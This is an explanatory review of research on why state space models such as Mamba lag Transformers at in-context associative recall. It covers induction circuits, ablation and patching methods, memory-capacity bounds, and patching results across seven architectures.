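# Mechanistic evaluations of in-context recall: using model internals to explain why state space models lag Transformers

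## The recall task, the architectures and the ways of testing internals

In-context recall is the ability of a language model to produce information that appeared earlier in the same input. A model needs it to answer a question about a contract it has just read, or to finish a program with a variable name from two hundred lines above. Researchers usually study the ability on a small artificial task, associative recall (AR), in which the input lists pairs of symbols and then repeats the left-hand member of one pair. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, use this example:

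> A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

Each letter and digit is one token, the unit a language model reads and writes. The correct next token is 3, because 3 followed C the first time. The earlier C is the key token, the 3 after it is the value token, and the final C is the query token.

Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, can do this almost without error. State space models (SSMs) are a family of alternatives that use less compute and store earlier input in a memory of fixed size. They match Transformers on many benchmarks but are worse at recall. Accuracy on AR measures this shortfall without explaining it. A model that misses the 3 may have run out of memory to store it, or may never have connected it with the C. Two models with equal scores can also compute the answer so differently that one would fail on an input the other handles. A mechanistic evaluation therefore compares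 the measured internal causes of models' behaviour as well as their scores.

### One query and many

The pairs in AR change from one input to the next, so a model cannot solve the task by memorising that C goes with 3; the association exists only in the input. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, also draw keys and values from a single vocabulary, so a key in one sample may be a value in the next. Aryaman Arora and colleagues use separate vocabularies for keys and values and put a divider token before the query.

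Older versions of the task, which had one query at a fixed place and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, were too easy. Gu and Dao (2023) introduced Mamba, the SSM discussed most in this literature, and trained a two-layer version on a recall task with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and inputs 256 tokens long. Its accuracy stayed perfect on inputs of more than a million tokens. Other attention-free architectures passed similar tests but predicted real text less well than Transformers.

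*Zoology* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the attention-free models' deficit lay on a few tokens. These tokens complete a two-token sequence that already appeared in the passage and was rare in the training data. For instance, once a text has introduced the phrase "Hakuna Matata", the next "Hakuna" should lead to "Matata". (Simran Arora is a different person from Aryaman Arora.)

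They concluded that ordinary text requires several recalls in one pass, at varying distances, over a vocabulary larger than the number of dimensions in the model's vectors. They designed multi-query AR to include all three features. For every position i, if the same token occurred at an earlier position j, the model must output the token at position j+1. If the input is A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and the queries are A, C, F, E and B, the correct outputs are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The answer for B is further back than the answer for E, so the model can't get both right by always copying from the same distance.

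*Zoology* set the vocabulary at 8,192 tokens, and later work has kept that figure. *Memory by Design* (2026) still uses the same generator, with training inputs that run from 4 pairs in 64 tokens to 64 pairs in 256 tokens. Its two-layer models use vectors with between 64 and 256 dimensions. A model of that width can't give each of 8,192 tokens its own dimension, so it has to tell apart keys whose vectors overlap. A model that has only learned to name an arbitrary value from the list will be right about 3% of the time when the list has 32 pairs, which gives a rough floor for interpreting the scores.

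### Attention, recurrent state and the short convolution

The models in these comparisons share the same basic design. Each one turns tokens into vectors, passes the vectors through a stack of layers and computes its prediction from the last layer's output. A layer contains a sequence mixer, which moves information between token positions, and usually a small network that transforms each position separately. Only the sequence mixer can carry the 3 to the position where the model has to output it, so Simran Arora and colleagues vary the mixer and hold the rest of the design nearly constant.

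Attention, the Transformer's mixer, derives three vectors from each token's representation: a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. Every token gets all three, so they are not the same thing as the key token, value token and query token of the AR task. The output at position i is a weighted average of the value vectors up to that point:

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) and j running from 1 to i

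Here d is the length of the vectors, and the weights at each position add up to one. The model stores every past key and value vector in the KV-cache, without summarising or discarding any. At the final C, it can therefore compare that token with all eight tokens before it. However, the cache grows with every token, and the compute needed for training grows with the square of the input length.

A recurrent model keeps a recurrent state instead, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates at each token and then carries forward. Linear attention is the plainest case. It drops the exponential from the formula above, and this allows the whole past to collapse into one matrix S:

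Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with readout Sₜqₜ

The readout is a sum of all stored value vectors, each weighted by how well its key vector matches the current query vector. If the stored key vectors are all at right angles, a query vector equal to one of them returns only its value vector. If there are more key vectors than dimensions, some must overlap, and the readout mixes parts of the wrong values with the right one. This interference is the intuition behind attributing the gap between state space models and Transformers to limited memory.

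Mamba has a more elaborate update. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, with readout yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

The vector xₜ is the current token's representation as it enters the layer, and hₜ is the recurrent state. Aₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, Bₜ sets what it writes, and Cₜ sets what it reads out (these letters are unrelated to the tokens A and C). In earlier SSMs these quantities were the same for every token. Mamba computes them from the token, and the most important of them is the selection gate Δₜ. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) gives the gate in Mamba-2, the successor model, as softplus(⟨w, xₜ⟩ + δ). The dot product with the learned vector w reduces the token's representation to one number, δ shifts that number, and softplus makes the result positive.

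The gate acts on both halves of the update at once, because Aₜ = exp(ΔₜA), where A is negative, while Bₜ is proportional to Δₜ. When Δₜ is high, Aₜ is close to zero and the write is strong, so the layer wipes its old state and fills it with the current token. When Δₜ is low, Aₜ is close to one and the write is close to nothing, and the token passes almost without trace. Gu and Dao prove that for a state of a single number, with A = −1, the update reduces to

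hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where gₜ lies between 0 and 1. Some arithmetic on the AR example shows how delicate this is. Say the layer writes the 3 into its state when the 3 arrives. Five tokens follow: F, 9, D, 1 and C. With a gate value of 0.1 at each of them, 0.9⁵ or about 59% of the stored trace remains at the end. With a gate value of 0.5, 3% remains. Retaining the 3 thus depends on what the gate does at tokens that have nothing to do with it. And as Yarden and colleagues point out, the gate is a function of the current token's representation only, so relevance can influence it only if earlier processing has already put that relevance into the representation.

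In all these recurrences, the key and value tokens arrive at separate steps, but the layer needs both in the same write to store them as a pair. The short convolution, a small filter in front of the SSM in each Mamba block, can supply both. With Mamba's default width of four, it replaces the vector at each position with a weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. The weights are learned separately for each dimension and, after training, are the same for every input. The filtered vector at the position of the 3 can therefore contain information from both the 3 and the C. Only an experiment can show whether a trained Mamba uses the filter this way.

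Five other architectures recur in the comparisons.

- Based pairs linear attention with ordinary attention over a small sliding window, as little as 64 tokens wide, in the design of Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. The version that Aryaman Arora and colleagues test alternates short-convolution layers with linear-attention layers.
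- DeltaNet is linear attention with a self-correcting write. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) gives the added term as (vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ, in place of vₜkₜᵀ. The subtracted part is whatever the state already returns for that key vector. If the key vector has length one, the next read returns the new value alone, where linear attention would return the old and new values added together. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, made it practical to train at moderate scale.
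- H3 places an SSM between two multiplicative gates, with a short convolution in front. The SSM's parameters do not vary with the input.
- Hyena has H3's layout but replaces the SSM with a convolution that can span the whole input, whose filter comes from a small network.
- BaseConv is a minimal model that Simran Arora and colleagues designed so that they could prove things about it. It multiplies a linear projection of the input, element by element, by a convolution of the input.

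H3, Hyena and BaseConv are at a disadvantage on multi-query AR because their filters weight past tokens by distance, regardless of content, and a matching key can appear at any distance.

### Induction and direct retrieval

The best-understood solution to AR is the one that Transformers learn. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a circuit of two attention heads in different layers, where a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, counting from 1, the key token is at position 3, the value token at position 4 and the query token at position 9.

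At the start, position 4 holds "3" and position 9 holds "C". The two positions have no information in common, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason two layers are needed.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. For example, position 2 now holds "2, preceded by A", position 4 holds "3, preceded by C", and position 6 holds "9, preceded by F".

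In the second layer, the induction head builds its key vectors from the part of each position that records the preceding token, and its query vector from the current token. At position 9 the query vector encodes C, so it matches the key vector at position 4, where the preceding token is C. It does not match the key vector at position 3, which holds the original C, because the token before that was a 2. The head therefore attends to position 4 and copies the 3 from there to position 9, which raises the probability of 3 as the next token.

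Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head has to attend to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and its output has to raise the probability of the token it attends to. Random sequences are the right test because statistics from the training data don't help predict how they continue.

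The same two steps are possible without attention heads, and induction here means any mechanism that first associates the key with its value at an intermediate position and then fetches the answer from there. Aryaman Arora and colleagues contrast it with direct retrieval, in which a single layer writes the answer's information to the query token and no intermediate storage is visible between layers. A recurrent layer can in principle do this by itself, carrying its state across all the pairs and reading out the 3 when the second C arrives. However, someone who inspects activations only between layers will classify a mechanism as direct retrieval even if the layer internally ties the C to the 3 before fetching it.

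### Ablation, retraining and probes

Suppose a two-layer model answers 3 and someone suspects induction. There are several ways to check, and they don't all answer the same question.

One way to test a model's internals is to ablate a component, that is, to disable it and run the trained model again. If the suspected induction head copies the 3 to position 9, the model should fail to produce the answer without that head. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in their analysis of 34 Transformers. In small models made only of attention layers, induction heads seemed to provide almost all of the benefit that earlier tokens give in predicting later ones. They did not ablate their full-scale models, and they call the evidence there correlational.

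Removing any part of a network may hurt its performance, so an ablation needs a control. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) compares zeroing the output of every induction head with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads, in language models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without induction heads, the two smaller models predicted synthetic sequences at chance level. The largest stayed above chance but fell far below its normal accuracy, so other components presumably contributed to its predictions. Zeroing the randomly chosen heads made little difference.

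A head may never output zero in normal use, so setting its output to zero may disrupt later layers for that reason alone. Some experimenters prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses this method on a two-layer Transformer with two previous-token heads and two induction heads. When a model has duplicate heads like these, disabling one may understate how much the model relies on the mechanism.

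Researchers also use "ablation" to mean training a new model without a component, which is a different experiment from removing the component from a trained model. Ablating a trained model shows what its weights depend on, while retraining shows whether the training process can find another solution without the component. For example, a Mamba that loses the 3 when its short convolution is switched off might have learned to link C and 3 some other way if it had been trained without the convolution.

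The change can also be an addition. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction needs two attention layers only because position 4 must first learn what preceded it, a one-layer model should manage once it gets that information for free. They altered attention so that each key vector became a trainable mixture of the current token's key vector and the previous token's:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

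where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. In the AR example, the key vector at position 4 then contains some of the C before any other layer has acted. One-layer models with this "smeared key" did develop the ability that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. It is a convolution of width two in all but name, which makes it a useful precedent for thinking about Mamba's filter.

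A retrained model's failure is harder to interpret than its success, because the model may have been unable to represent a solution or the training run may have gone badly. For example, Okpekpe and Orvieto find that recurrent models learn multi-query AR only within a narrow range of learning rates.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that an experimenter trains to predict a given piece of information from a model's activations, without changing the model. To look for induction in the example, an experimenter would collect the vectors at value tokens after the first layer, over many inputs, and train a probe to predict the key that came before. If the probe recovers C from position 4, the first layer has moved information about C to that position.

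Probing requires a property that can serve as a classifier's label. Yarden and colleagues study a Mamba model that must find one entry in a synthetic phonebook. In most of their experiments the answer is a ten-digit phone number, but to probe the recurrent state they replaced the numbers with professions from a closed list of 20. They then trained a separate probe at each layer to predict the target's profession from the state. Comparing layers shows how early the information becomes readable. But a probe can succeed on information that the rest of the network ignores. For example, a trace of C at position 4 doesn't prove that the second layer uses it when it outputs 3.

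### Interchange interventions and the restoration score

An interchange intervention, or patching, directly tests whether a model uses an activation. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, substitutes an internal activation from one run for the same activation in the other, and lets the computation continue. If the output changes, the activation has a causal effect on it. The activation can be the whole vector that enters a layer at one position, or something much narrower. For example, Yarden and colleagues patch only the values of Mamba's selection gates at the ten digits of the target phone number.

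For AR, Aryaman Arora and colleagues use the method to restore lost information. Suppose the original input is A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C. To corrupt it, they replace the key, the first C, with another token, for example giving A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C. The query now has no match, so a model that was answering by association can do little better than guess among the four values. They then run the corrupted input again, but overwrite the vector entering the second layer at one position with the one from the original run. The position where this restores the correct answer shows which mechanism the model uses.

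If patching position 4, the value token, repairs the output, the model is doing induction. In the original run, the vector at that position encoded "3, preceded by C", so restoring it lets the query token find a match again. Patching position 9, the query token, would have no effect in the same model, because at this stage that token holds the same information in both runs.

If the repair works at position 9, the query token, the model is using direct retrieval, meaning that the first layer has put the answer in the original run's vector there before the second layer begins.

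If it works at position 3, the key token, the second layer must still be reading the key from its original place, so the model is again doing direct retrieval, one layer later.

Each such experiment yields three quantities, all of them probabilities that the model assigns to the correct answer. The original likelihood comes from the intact input, the corrupted likelihood from the input with the altered key, and the restored likelihood from the corrupted input with the patch. A normalised score puts the result on a common scale:

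(restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch recovered none of the probability lost to the corruption, and 1 means it recovered all of it. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.90 on the original input, 0.05 on the corrupted one and 0.475 after the patch, the score is 0.425 / 0.85, or one half. Scores can therefore be compared between a model that starts from 0.90 and one that starts from 0.60.

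The normalised score is unreliable when the model cannot do the task. In the AR experiment of Aryaman Arora and colleagues, the widest BaseConv model gave the right answer a likelihood of 8.5% on original inputs and 7.8% on corrupted ones. Patching raised the latter to 8.1% at the key token, 8.3% at the value token and 8.2% at the query token. The normalised scores would be 0.43, 0.71 and 0.57, but they rest on differences of half a percentage point or less in a model that has barely learned the task. Without the raw likelihoods, these scores could be misread as evidence of a mechanism spread over three places, with a preference for induction.

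## The memory-limit explanation

The usual explanation for the recall gap is that recurrent models run out of memory. A recurrent state never grows, so beyond some input length it has to lose information that a Transformer's KV-cache would keep. A short proof shows that this limit exists, but the experiments that made the explanation popular don't show whether trained models fail because they have reached it.

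### The recall deficit in trained models

In *Zoology*, Simran Arora and colleagues pretrained 17 language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a standard text collection called the Pile. They compared the perplexity of attention models with that of gated convolutions, the family that includes H3 and Hyena. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. They counted a two-token sequence as rare if it occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. Recall tokens, which complete a repeat of a rare sequence, such as the second "Matata", made up 6.4% of the text and accounted, on average, for 82% of the perplexity gap between the gated convolutions and attention.

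Extra parameters did not make up for Hyena's weaker recall. On the recall tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters reached a perplexity of 2.41, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion reached a worse 3.43. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena and attention had similar perplexity on all other tokens (10.75 and 10.62), but Hyena's was much higher on the recall tokens (3.83, compared with 1.98 for attention).

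So the deficit is specific to recall. Simran Arora and colleagues attributed it to filters whose weights are the same for every input, not to a shortage of memory. They closed more than 80% of the recall gap by adding input-dependent operations at the repeated two-token sequences in fewer than 10% of BaseConv's layers. Mamba's gates already depend on the input, so this explanation can't simply be extended to Mamba.

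The Based paper tests the link to memory more directly. Simran Arora and colleagues trained six kinds of sequence mixer on multi-query AR, with 4 to 64 pairs in 256 tokens, and tested them on up to 256 pairs in 1,024 tokens. They varied the settings that determine how much each model stores. Within an architecture, a larger state almost always meant higher accuracy. But accuracy also differed between architectures with states of the same size. Among the existing designs, Mamba made the best use of a small state, and H3 and Hyena did much worse. The trend within each architecture can't be attributed to memory alone, because one of the settings they varied was the model's width, and a wider model also has more parameters and more room to keep its key vectors apart.

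In the same paper, a Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 73.2% on FDA, a test of retrieving information from real documents, while a Mamba model of the same size scored 12.9%. On common-sense questions, which have short prompts, the Transformer averaged 47.6% and Mamba averaged 46.8%.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, argued explicitly that the fixed state is the cause. Their main task was copying: the model reads a string of random letters and has to reproduce it, so it can't afford to discard anything. They trained Transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters on strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the Transformers to learn the task. For strings of up to 30 letters, the factor was about ten. (Other researchers have since objected that such comparisons are very sensitive to the learning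 rate; Jelassi and colleagues tried three values for Mamba.)

They also trained models to copy strings of up to 50 letters until all of them were perfect, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings were longer than those in training, while the best Transformer stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. A Mamba of the same size could learn to copy 300 letters when it trained on strings of that length, so the early failure came from learning a procedure that did not extend to longer strings, not from running out of memory.

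A lookup task gives better evidence that memory is the limit. The model gets a string and a query, which is a short sequence from that string, and has to output what follows the query in the string. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than the 30 tokens used in training when the query came after the string, but generalised perfectly when the query came first. A model given the query first can ignore everything that doesn't match it, so it has very little to store. However, Yarden and colleagues point out that pretrained Mamba models retrieve poorly even when the query comes first.

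Jelassi and colleagues then compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a synthetic phone book (with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777"), two worked examples and a request for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba, although the Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general.

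In another test, the models had to copy passages of ordinary text. Shuffling the words made copying harder for Transformers and much harder for Mamba, and the largest Mamba failed on every shuffled string of length 300. Jelassi and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's fixed-size state, since shuffled text is harder to compress. But shuffled text is also unlike the training data, which could hurt a model even if it had enough memory.

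In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) removed most of the remaining differences between the models by training 8-billion-parameter versions on identical data. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29.2% and the Transformer 46.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with five solved questions in the prompt. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the scores were 48.7% and 50.1%. Mamba-2's state was the same size in both runs, so limited memory can't have caused most of the earlier gap. Phone-book lookup, however, remained hard for the SSMs regardless of how long they trained.

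### Why a fixed state must eventually fail

A state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible configurations. To copy n tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of size V, a model must end up in a different configuration for each of the Vⁿ possible strings. It therefore needs

b ≥ n log₂ V

For 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, this is about 1,410 bits.

Jelassi and colleagues derive an error rate from this. Once the string has ended, the model receives nothing new except its own output, so its state at that moment determines everything it will write. Each state leads to one output string. If the number of possible states is |S|, the model can copy at most |S| of the Vⁿ strings correctly, and on uniformly random strings its error rate is at least

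1 − |S| / Vⁿ

If the state is more than one bit too small, the model fails on more than half of the strings. The proof assumes only that the number of possible states is finite. It holds for any number of parameters, any depth and any amount of computation between tokens, so a better update rule cannot avoid the limit. The assumption is needed because a single number with unlimited digits could encode a string of any length, though real hardware cannot store such a number.

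The memory requirement also applies to Transformers, which meet it because their cache grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that copies a string by looking up the last few tokens it has written. It finds the same run of tokens in the input and outputs the token that follows. This works as long as no run of that length occurs twice in the input. The number of parameters grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, but the memory grows roughly in proportion to the length, which is close to the minimum needed for copying.

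When the query comes last in AR, the model has to retain every value in the list, as it does for copying, even though it outputs only one. Take the 10,000 lists of the form A ? C ? F ? D ?, with a digit in each gap. If two different lists left the model in the same state, it would answer every query identically for both. The lists differ in at least one digit, so the model's answer to the query for that digit would be wrong for at least one of them. The model therefore needs 10,000 distinct states, or 14 bits, to output a single digit reliably.

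*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves the general version. In the proof, two parties share a recurrent model. The first runs it over the list and sends the final state to the second, who continues from that state with any query they choose. If the model can do AR, the second party can recover any answer this way, so the state must contain the information in the whole list. A model whose memory in bits grows more slowly than the input length will therefore fail at AR once the input is long enough.

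Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, does not change this, because the model computes those steps from the same state. Wen and colleagues allow the precision of each number to increase with the logarithm of the input length, so a state with a fixed number of entries can hold more bits on longer inputs, but still too few. Under the same assumption, they show that a constant-size Transformer can solve the task. The Based paper has a similar lower bound for multi-query AR, under the assumption that the entries of the state are bounded.

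As Wen and colleagues stress, these theorems imply that the maximum input length for recall in a recurrent model is proportional to the size of its state, and the model may recall perfectly well from shorter inputs. The argument also assumes that the query comes after the context and that the model reads the context only once.

### An apparent counterexample

In *State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024) prove that a two-layer SSM can solve AR without error, with a parameter count that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their construction places feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, before and after an SSM layer. Together these layers approximate attention's selection of the best-matching token. Nishikawa and Suzuki prove a similar result for copying, which they present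 as avoiding memory that grows in proportion to the string's length.

Their theorem, however, limits the number of parameters, while the counting argument is about the state. Parameters are the same for every input, so they can't hold the pairs in a particular list. Nishikawa and Suzuki write the SSM as a convolution with a window that covers the entire list, and the size of the window does not affect their parameter count. A model that computes its output this way can access all the earlier tokens, much as attention can. If it runs as a recurrence instead, the state has to carry that information, and the theorem sets no limit on the precision of the numbers in the state. If that precision is finite, the counting bound still applies.

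Both results can therefore be true. AR needs few parameters, but it needs a lot of memory when the query comes last. Nishikawa and Suzuki consider only SSMs whose filters do not depend on the input, which excludes Mamba. They also leave open whether training would find their solution.

### Interference between stored pairs

The counting argument considers the best case, because it assumes that the state can use any code. Actual recurrent layers write and read in simple ways, and they can fail to retrieve a value long before the state reaches its capacity in bits.

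In linear attention with two-dimensional key vectors and single numbers as values, the state is a pair of numbers. Each write adds the key vector, multiplied by its value, to the state, and each read takes the dot product of the state and the query vector.

Suppose the model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under the key (0, 1). Its state is then (5, 7). A query of (1, 0) returns exactly 5 and a query of (0, 1) returns exactly 7, because the keys are at right angles.

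Now it stores 4 under a third key, (0.707, 0.707). This adds 2.83 to both entries, and the state becomes (7.83, 9.83). The first query returns 7.83 instead of 5, and the second returns 9.83 instead of 7. The third key returns 12.48 instead of 4. In two dimensions, any third key would have changed the value returned for at least one of the first two.

DeltaNet's self-correcting write does not increase the state's capacity. Before the third write, the state already returns 8.48 for the new key, so DeltaNet would write the difference, −4.48, leaving a state of about (1.83, 3.83). The newest key then correctly returns 4, but the older two now return incorrect values, 1.83 and 3.83.

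The linear-attention state still contains the information. If all three values are known to be whole digits, the state (7.828, 9.828) identifies them uniquely, since 4 is the only digit that gives a fractional part of .828 when multiplied by 0.707. Subtracting 2.828 from each entry leaves 5 and 7. Two 32-bit numbers have ample space for three digits. The readout fails because a dot product can't do this decoding. Later layers can correct some interference, and in AR the right token only has to score higher than the others, so small errors may do no harm. But each additional overlapping key makes the margin smaller.

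Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove a memory limit that depends on the number of entries in the state, not the number of bits, so it holds even with unlimited precision. In their task, a model has to use one of R keys to find an earlier vector, then apply to it a noisy relationship inferred from the sequence. Softmax attention needs a width that grows only with log R, while a class of SSMs with input-dependent gates in the first layer needs a number of state dimensions nearly proportional to R.

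Mamba-2 has such gates in every layer, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. But Arda and colleagues trained two-layer Mamba-2 models and Transformers with R ranging from 8 to 128. They scored the models on a scale where 0 means ignoring the history and 1 means optimal prediction. As R increased, the smallest width that scored 0.8 stayed between 10 and 24 for the Transformer but rose steeply for Mamba-2.

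### The bound applied to an 8-billion-parameter model

A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how far a large model is from the counting limit. A ten-digit phone number carries 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33 bits, so 150 of them need about 5,000 bits. The names add another 4,500 bits at 30 bits each, which is enough to distinguish a billion names.

The Mamba-2 model that Waleffe and colleagues trained has 56 layers. From the dimensions they report, each layer has 128 heads, and each head has a state of 64 × 128 numbers. The whole state has

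56 × 128 × 64 × 128 = 58,720,256

entries, or about 59 million. If each entry held only one usable bit, the state could still store the phone book about 6,000 times over. Yet Wen and colleagues cite this study for the finding that Mamba and Mamba-2 were much worse than the Transformer at phone-book retrieval in a context of only about a thousand tokens.

Jelassi and colleagues saw the same difficulty with their own explanation. They note that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has enough bits to store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that their larger pretrained Mamba models failed to copy passages they had enough bits to store. They conclude that the Transformer's architecture makes copying easier, which is a weaker claim than saying that a recurrent model lacks the memory to hold the text.

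The state looks much smaller when compared with the KV-cache. The Transformer in the study by Waleffe and colleagues has 32 layers, and for every token, each layer stores a key vector and a value vector with 4,096 numbers each across all heads, or 262,144 numbers per token in total. Mamba-2's entire state is the size of the cache for 224 tokens, so it would be full after a long paragraph if it needed as much space per token. The Transformer uses far more memory for a phone number than the number's information content requires, but this keeps each token's entry from disturbing the others.

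The counting bound explains why any model with a fixed state must fail beyond some length, but a phone book of 150 entries is far shorter than that. The bound also can't explain why Mamba recalls more than H3 with a state of the same size. In practice, the usable capacity of a recurrent state can be thousands of times smaller than its raw capacity. Interference is one possible reason. Another is that the model never linked the number to the name when it wrote to the state, and a third is that its gates erased the number before the question came. A larger state would reduce interference, but it would not by itself make the model link the number to the name.

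## Where small trained models store a key and its value

To recall a pair, a model has to link the key with the value somewhere between reading them and answering. Aryaman Arora and colleagues looked for that link in small trained models by corrupting the key in the input, then finding the position where restoring the original internal vector repaired the answer. In attention and Based models, that position is the value token, as induction requires. Mamba scores almost as well, but its layers do not pass such an intermediate result to each other.

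### Seven architectures on one task

Arora and colleagues first released the study in May 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It compares attention, Based, Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena, H3 and BaseConv. The main models have two layers and vectors of 16 to 256 dimensions (the model's width). Each input lists 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, followed by a divider and one query.

Each model is trained on 100,032 inputs, repeated 16 times in batches of 32, for a total of 50,016 updates. Only the answer to the query counts towards the training loss, so nothing rewards a model for storing the pairs in any particular place. For every architecture and width, Arora and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 and reported the accuracy of the best run. They tested on 320 inputs, so each input changes the accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

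The models are nearly identical apart from the sequence mixer, though Mamba has no separate feed-forward network. The comparison matches models by width but not by memory, so differences in accuracy at the same width may be partly due to differences in state size.

Attention also gets position embeddings, vectors that encode each token's place in the input. Arora and colleagues at first gave these to every architecture by mistake. Recurrent models generally did worse with them, while attention at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62% without them. The first step of induction is to find the preceding token, and attention has no built-in way to track token order.

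### What the patches restore

Attention reached 100% accuracy at every width from 32 up. Based's best accuracy was 99.06%, and Mamba reached 91.25% at width 256. The patching results below give the probability of the correct answer, in percent, at width 256. Each patch replaces the vector entering the second layer at one token.

| Architecture | Patched token | Original | Corrupted | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
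| Attention | value | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Based | value | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 |
| Mamba | value | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Mamba | query | 90.3 | 4.9 | 90.3 |

The corrupted likelihoods are close to the 3% expected from guessing, so the corruption removes nearly everything the models knew about the answer. Attention and Based recover completely at the value token, which means that their first layer had recorded the key there and their second layer used the record. For Mamba, the normalised scores are

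value token: (5.4 − 4.9) / (90.3 − 4.9) ≈ 0.006

query token: (90.3 − 4.9) / (90.3 − 4.9) = 1

By the time Mamba's second layer starts, the query token already holds the information the model needs to answer. DeltaNet behaves the same way. Its original likelihood is 84.8%, and a patch at the query token restores 84.7%. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, as is half of Based, so linear attention alone does not lead to induction.

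Hyena's original likelihood is only 29.9%, and H3 and BaseConv fail at the task. Arora and colleagues excluded runs from their wider analysis if corrupting the key lowered the likelihood by one percentage point or less. Only one BaseConv run passed this filter, and it relied mostly on the value token.

The best Mamba, Hyena and H3 runs recover almost entirely at the query token, but worse runs recover partly there and partly at the key token. In the worse runs, the second layer does some of the retrieval by carrying the key forward in its state until the value arrives. Attention has no equivalent to this carried state. A position in a Transformer can only receive information from earlier positions, so the vector at the key token can never contain the value that comes after it.

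The score of 0.006 shows only that Mamba's second layer does not recover the answer from the value token. The vector there might still contain a trace of the key, which the second layer does not use because the first layer has already recovered the answer.

It is also unclear how much Based's result shows about which mechanism training tends to produce. Its first layer is a short convolution that reaches only a few tokens back, so it can't bring an answer from a distant pair to the query token. The linear-attention layer has to do that, and it can find the right value only if the value's position already contains the key. Two-layer Based can therefore hardly solve the task except by induction. Mamba has a short convolution and a recurrent state in every layer, so it could have used either mechanism.

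### One layer and three layers

If Mamba really retrieves the answer in a single layer, a model with only one layer should do as well. Arora and colleagues trained one-layer versions, and at width 256 Mamba improved from 91.25% to 96.25%. Hyena went from 29.69% to 31.56%. Attention and Based failed. (With one layer, Based consists only of its short convolution and is the same model as BaseConv.)

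This check removes an ambiguity in the patching result. Patching the query token would also succeed if the first layer had written only a pointer there, such as "the answer is at position 4", for the second layer to follow, because the 3 is still at position 4 in the corrupted input. A one-layer model has no later layer to follow a pointer, so Mamba at least doesn't need one.

The result is also evidence against limited memory as the cause of Mamba's remaining errors on this task. The one-layer model has half as many recurrent states as the two-layer model, yet it answered 16 more of the 320 test inputs correctly. The difference is small, and each figure comes from the best of several runs, but if memory were the problem, the two-layer model should have done better.

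Okpekpe and Orvieto independently reached the same result on multi-query AR. Their one-layer Mamba learned the task once they tuned the learning rate, while a one-layer Transformer did no better than random guessing at any width they tried. The one-layer Transformer's loss still dropped suddenly during training, much as it does in two-layer Transformers when induction heads form. Since this model never learned to recall, a sudden drop in loss is not enough to show that a model has learned induction.

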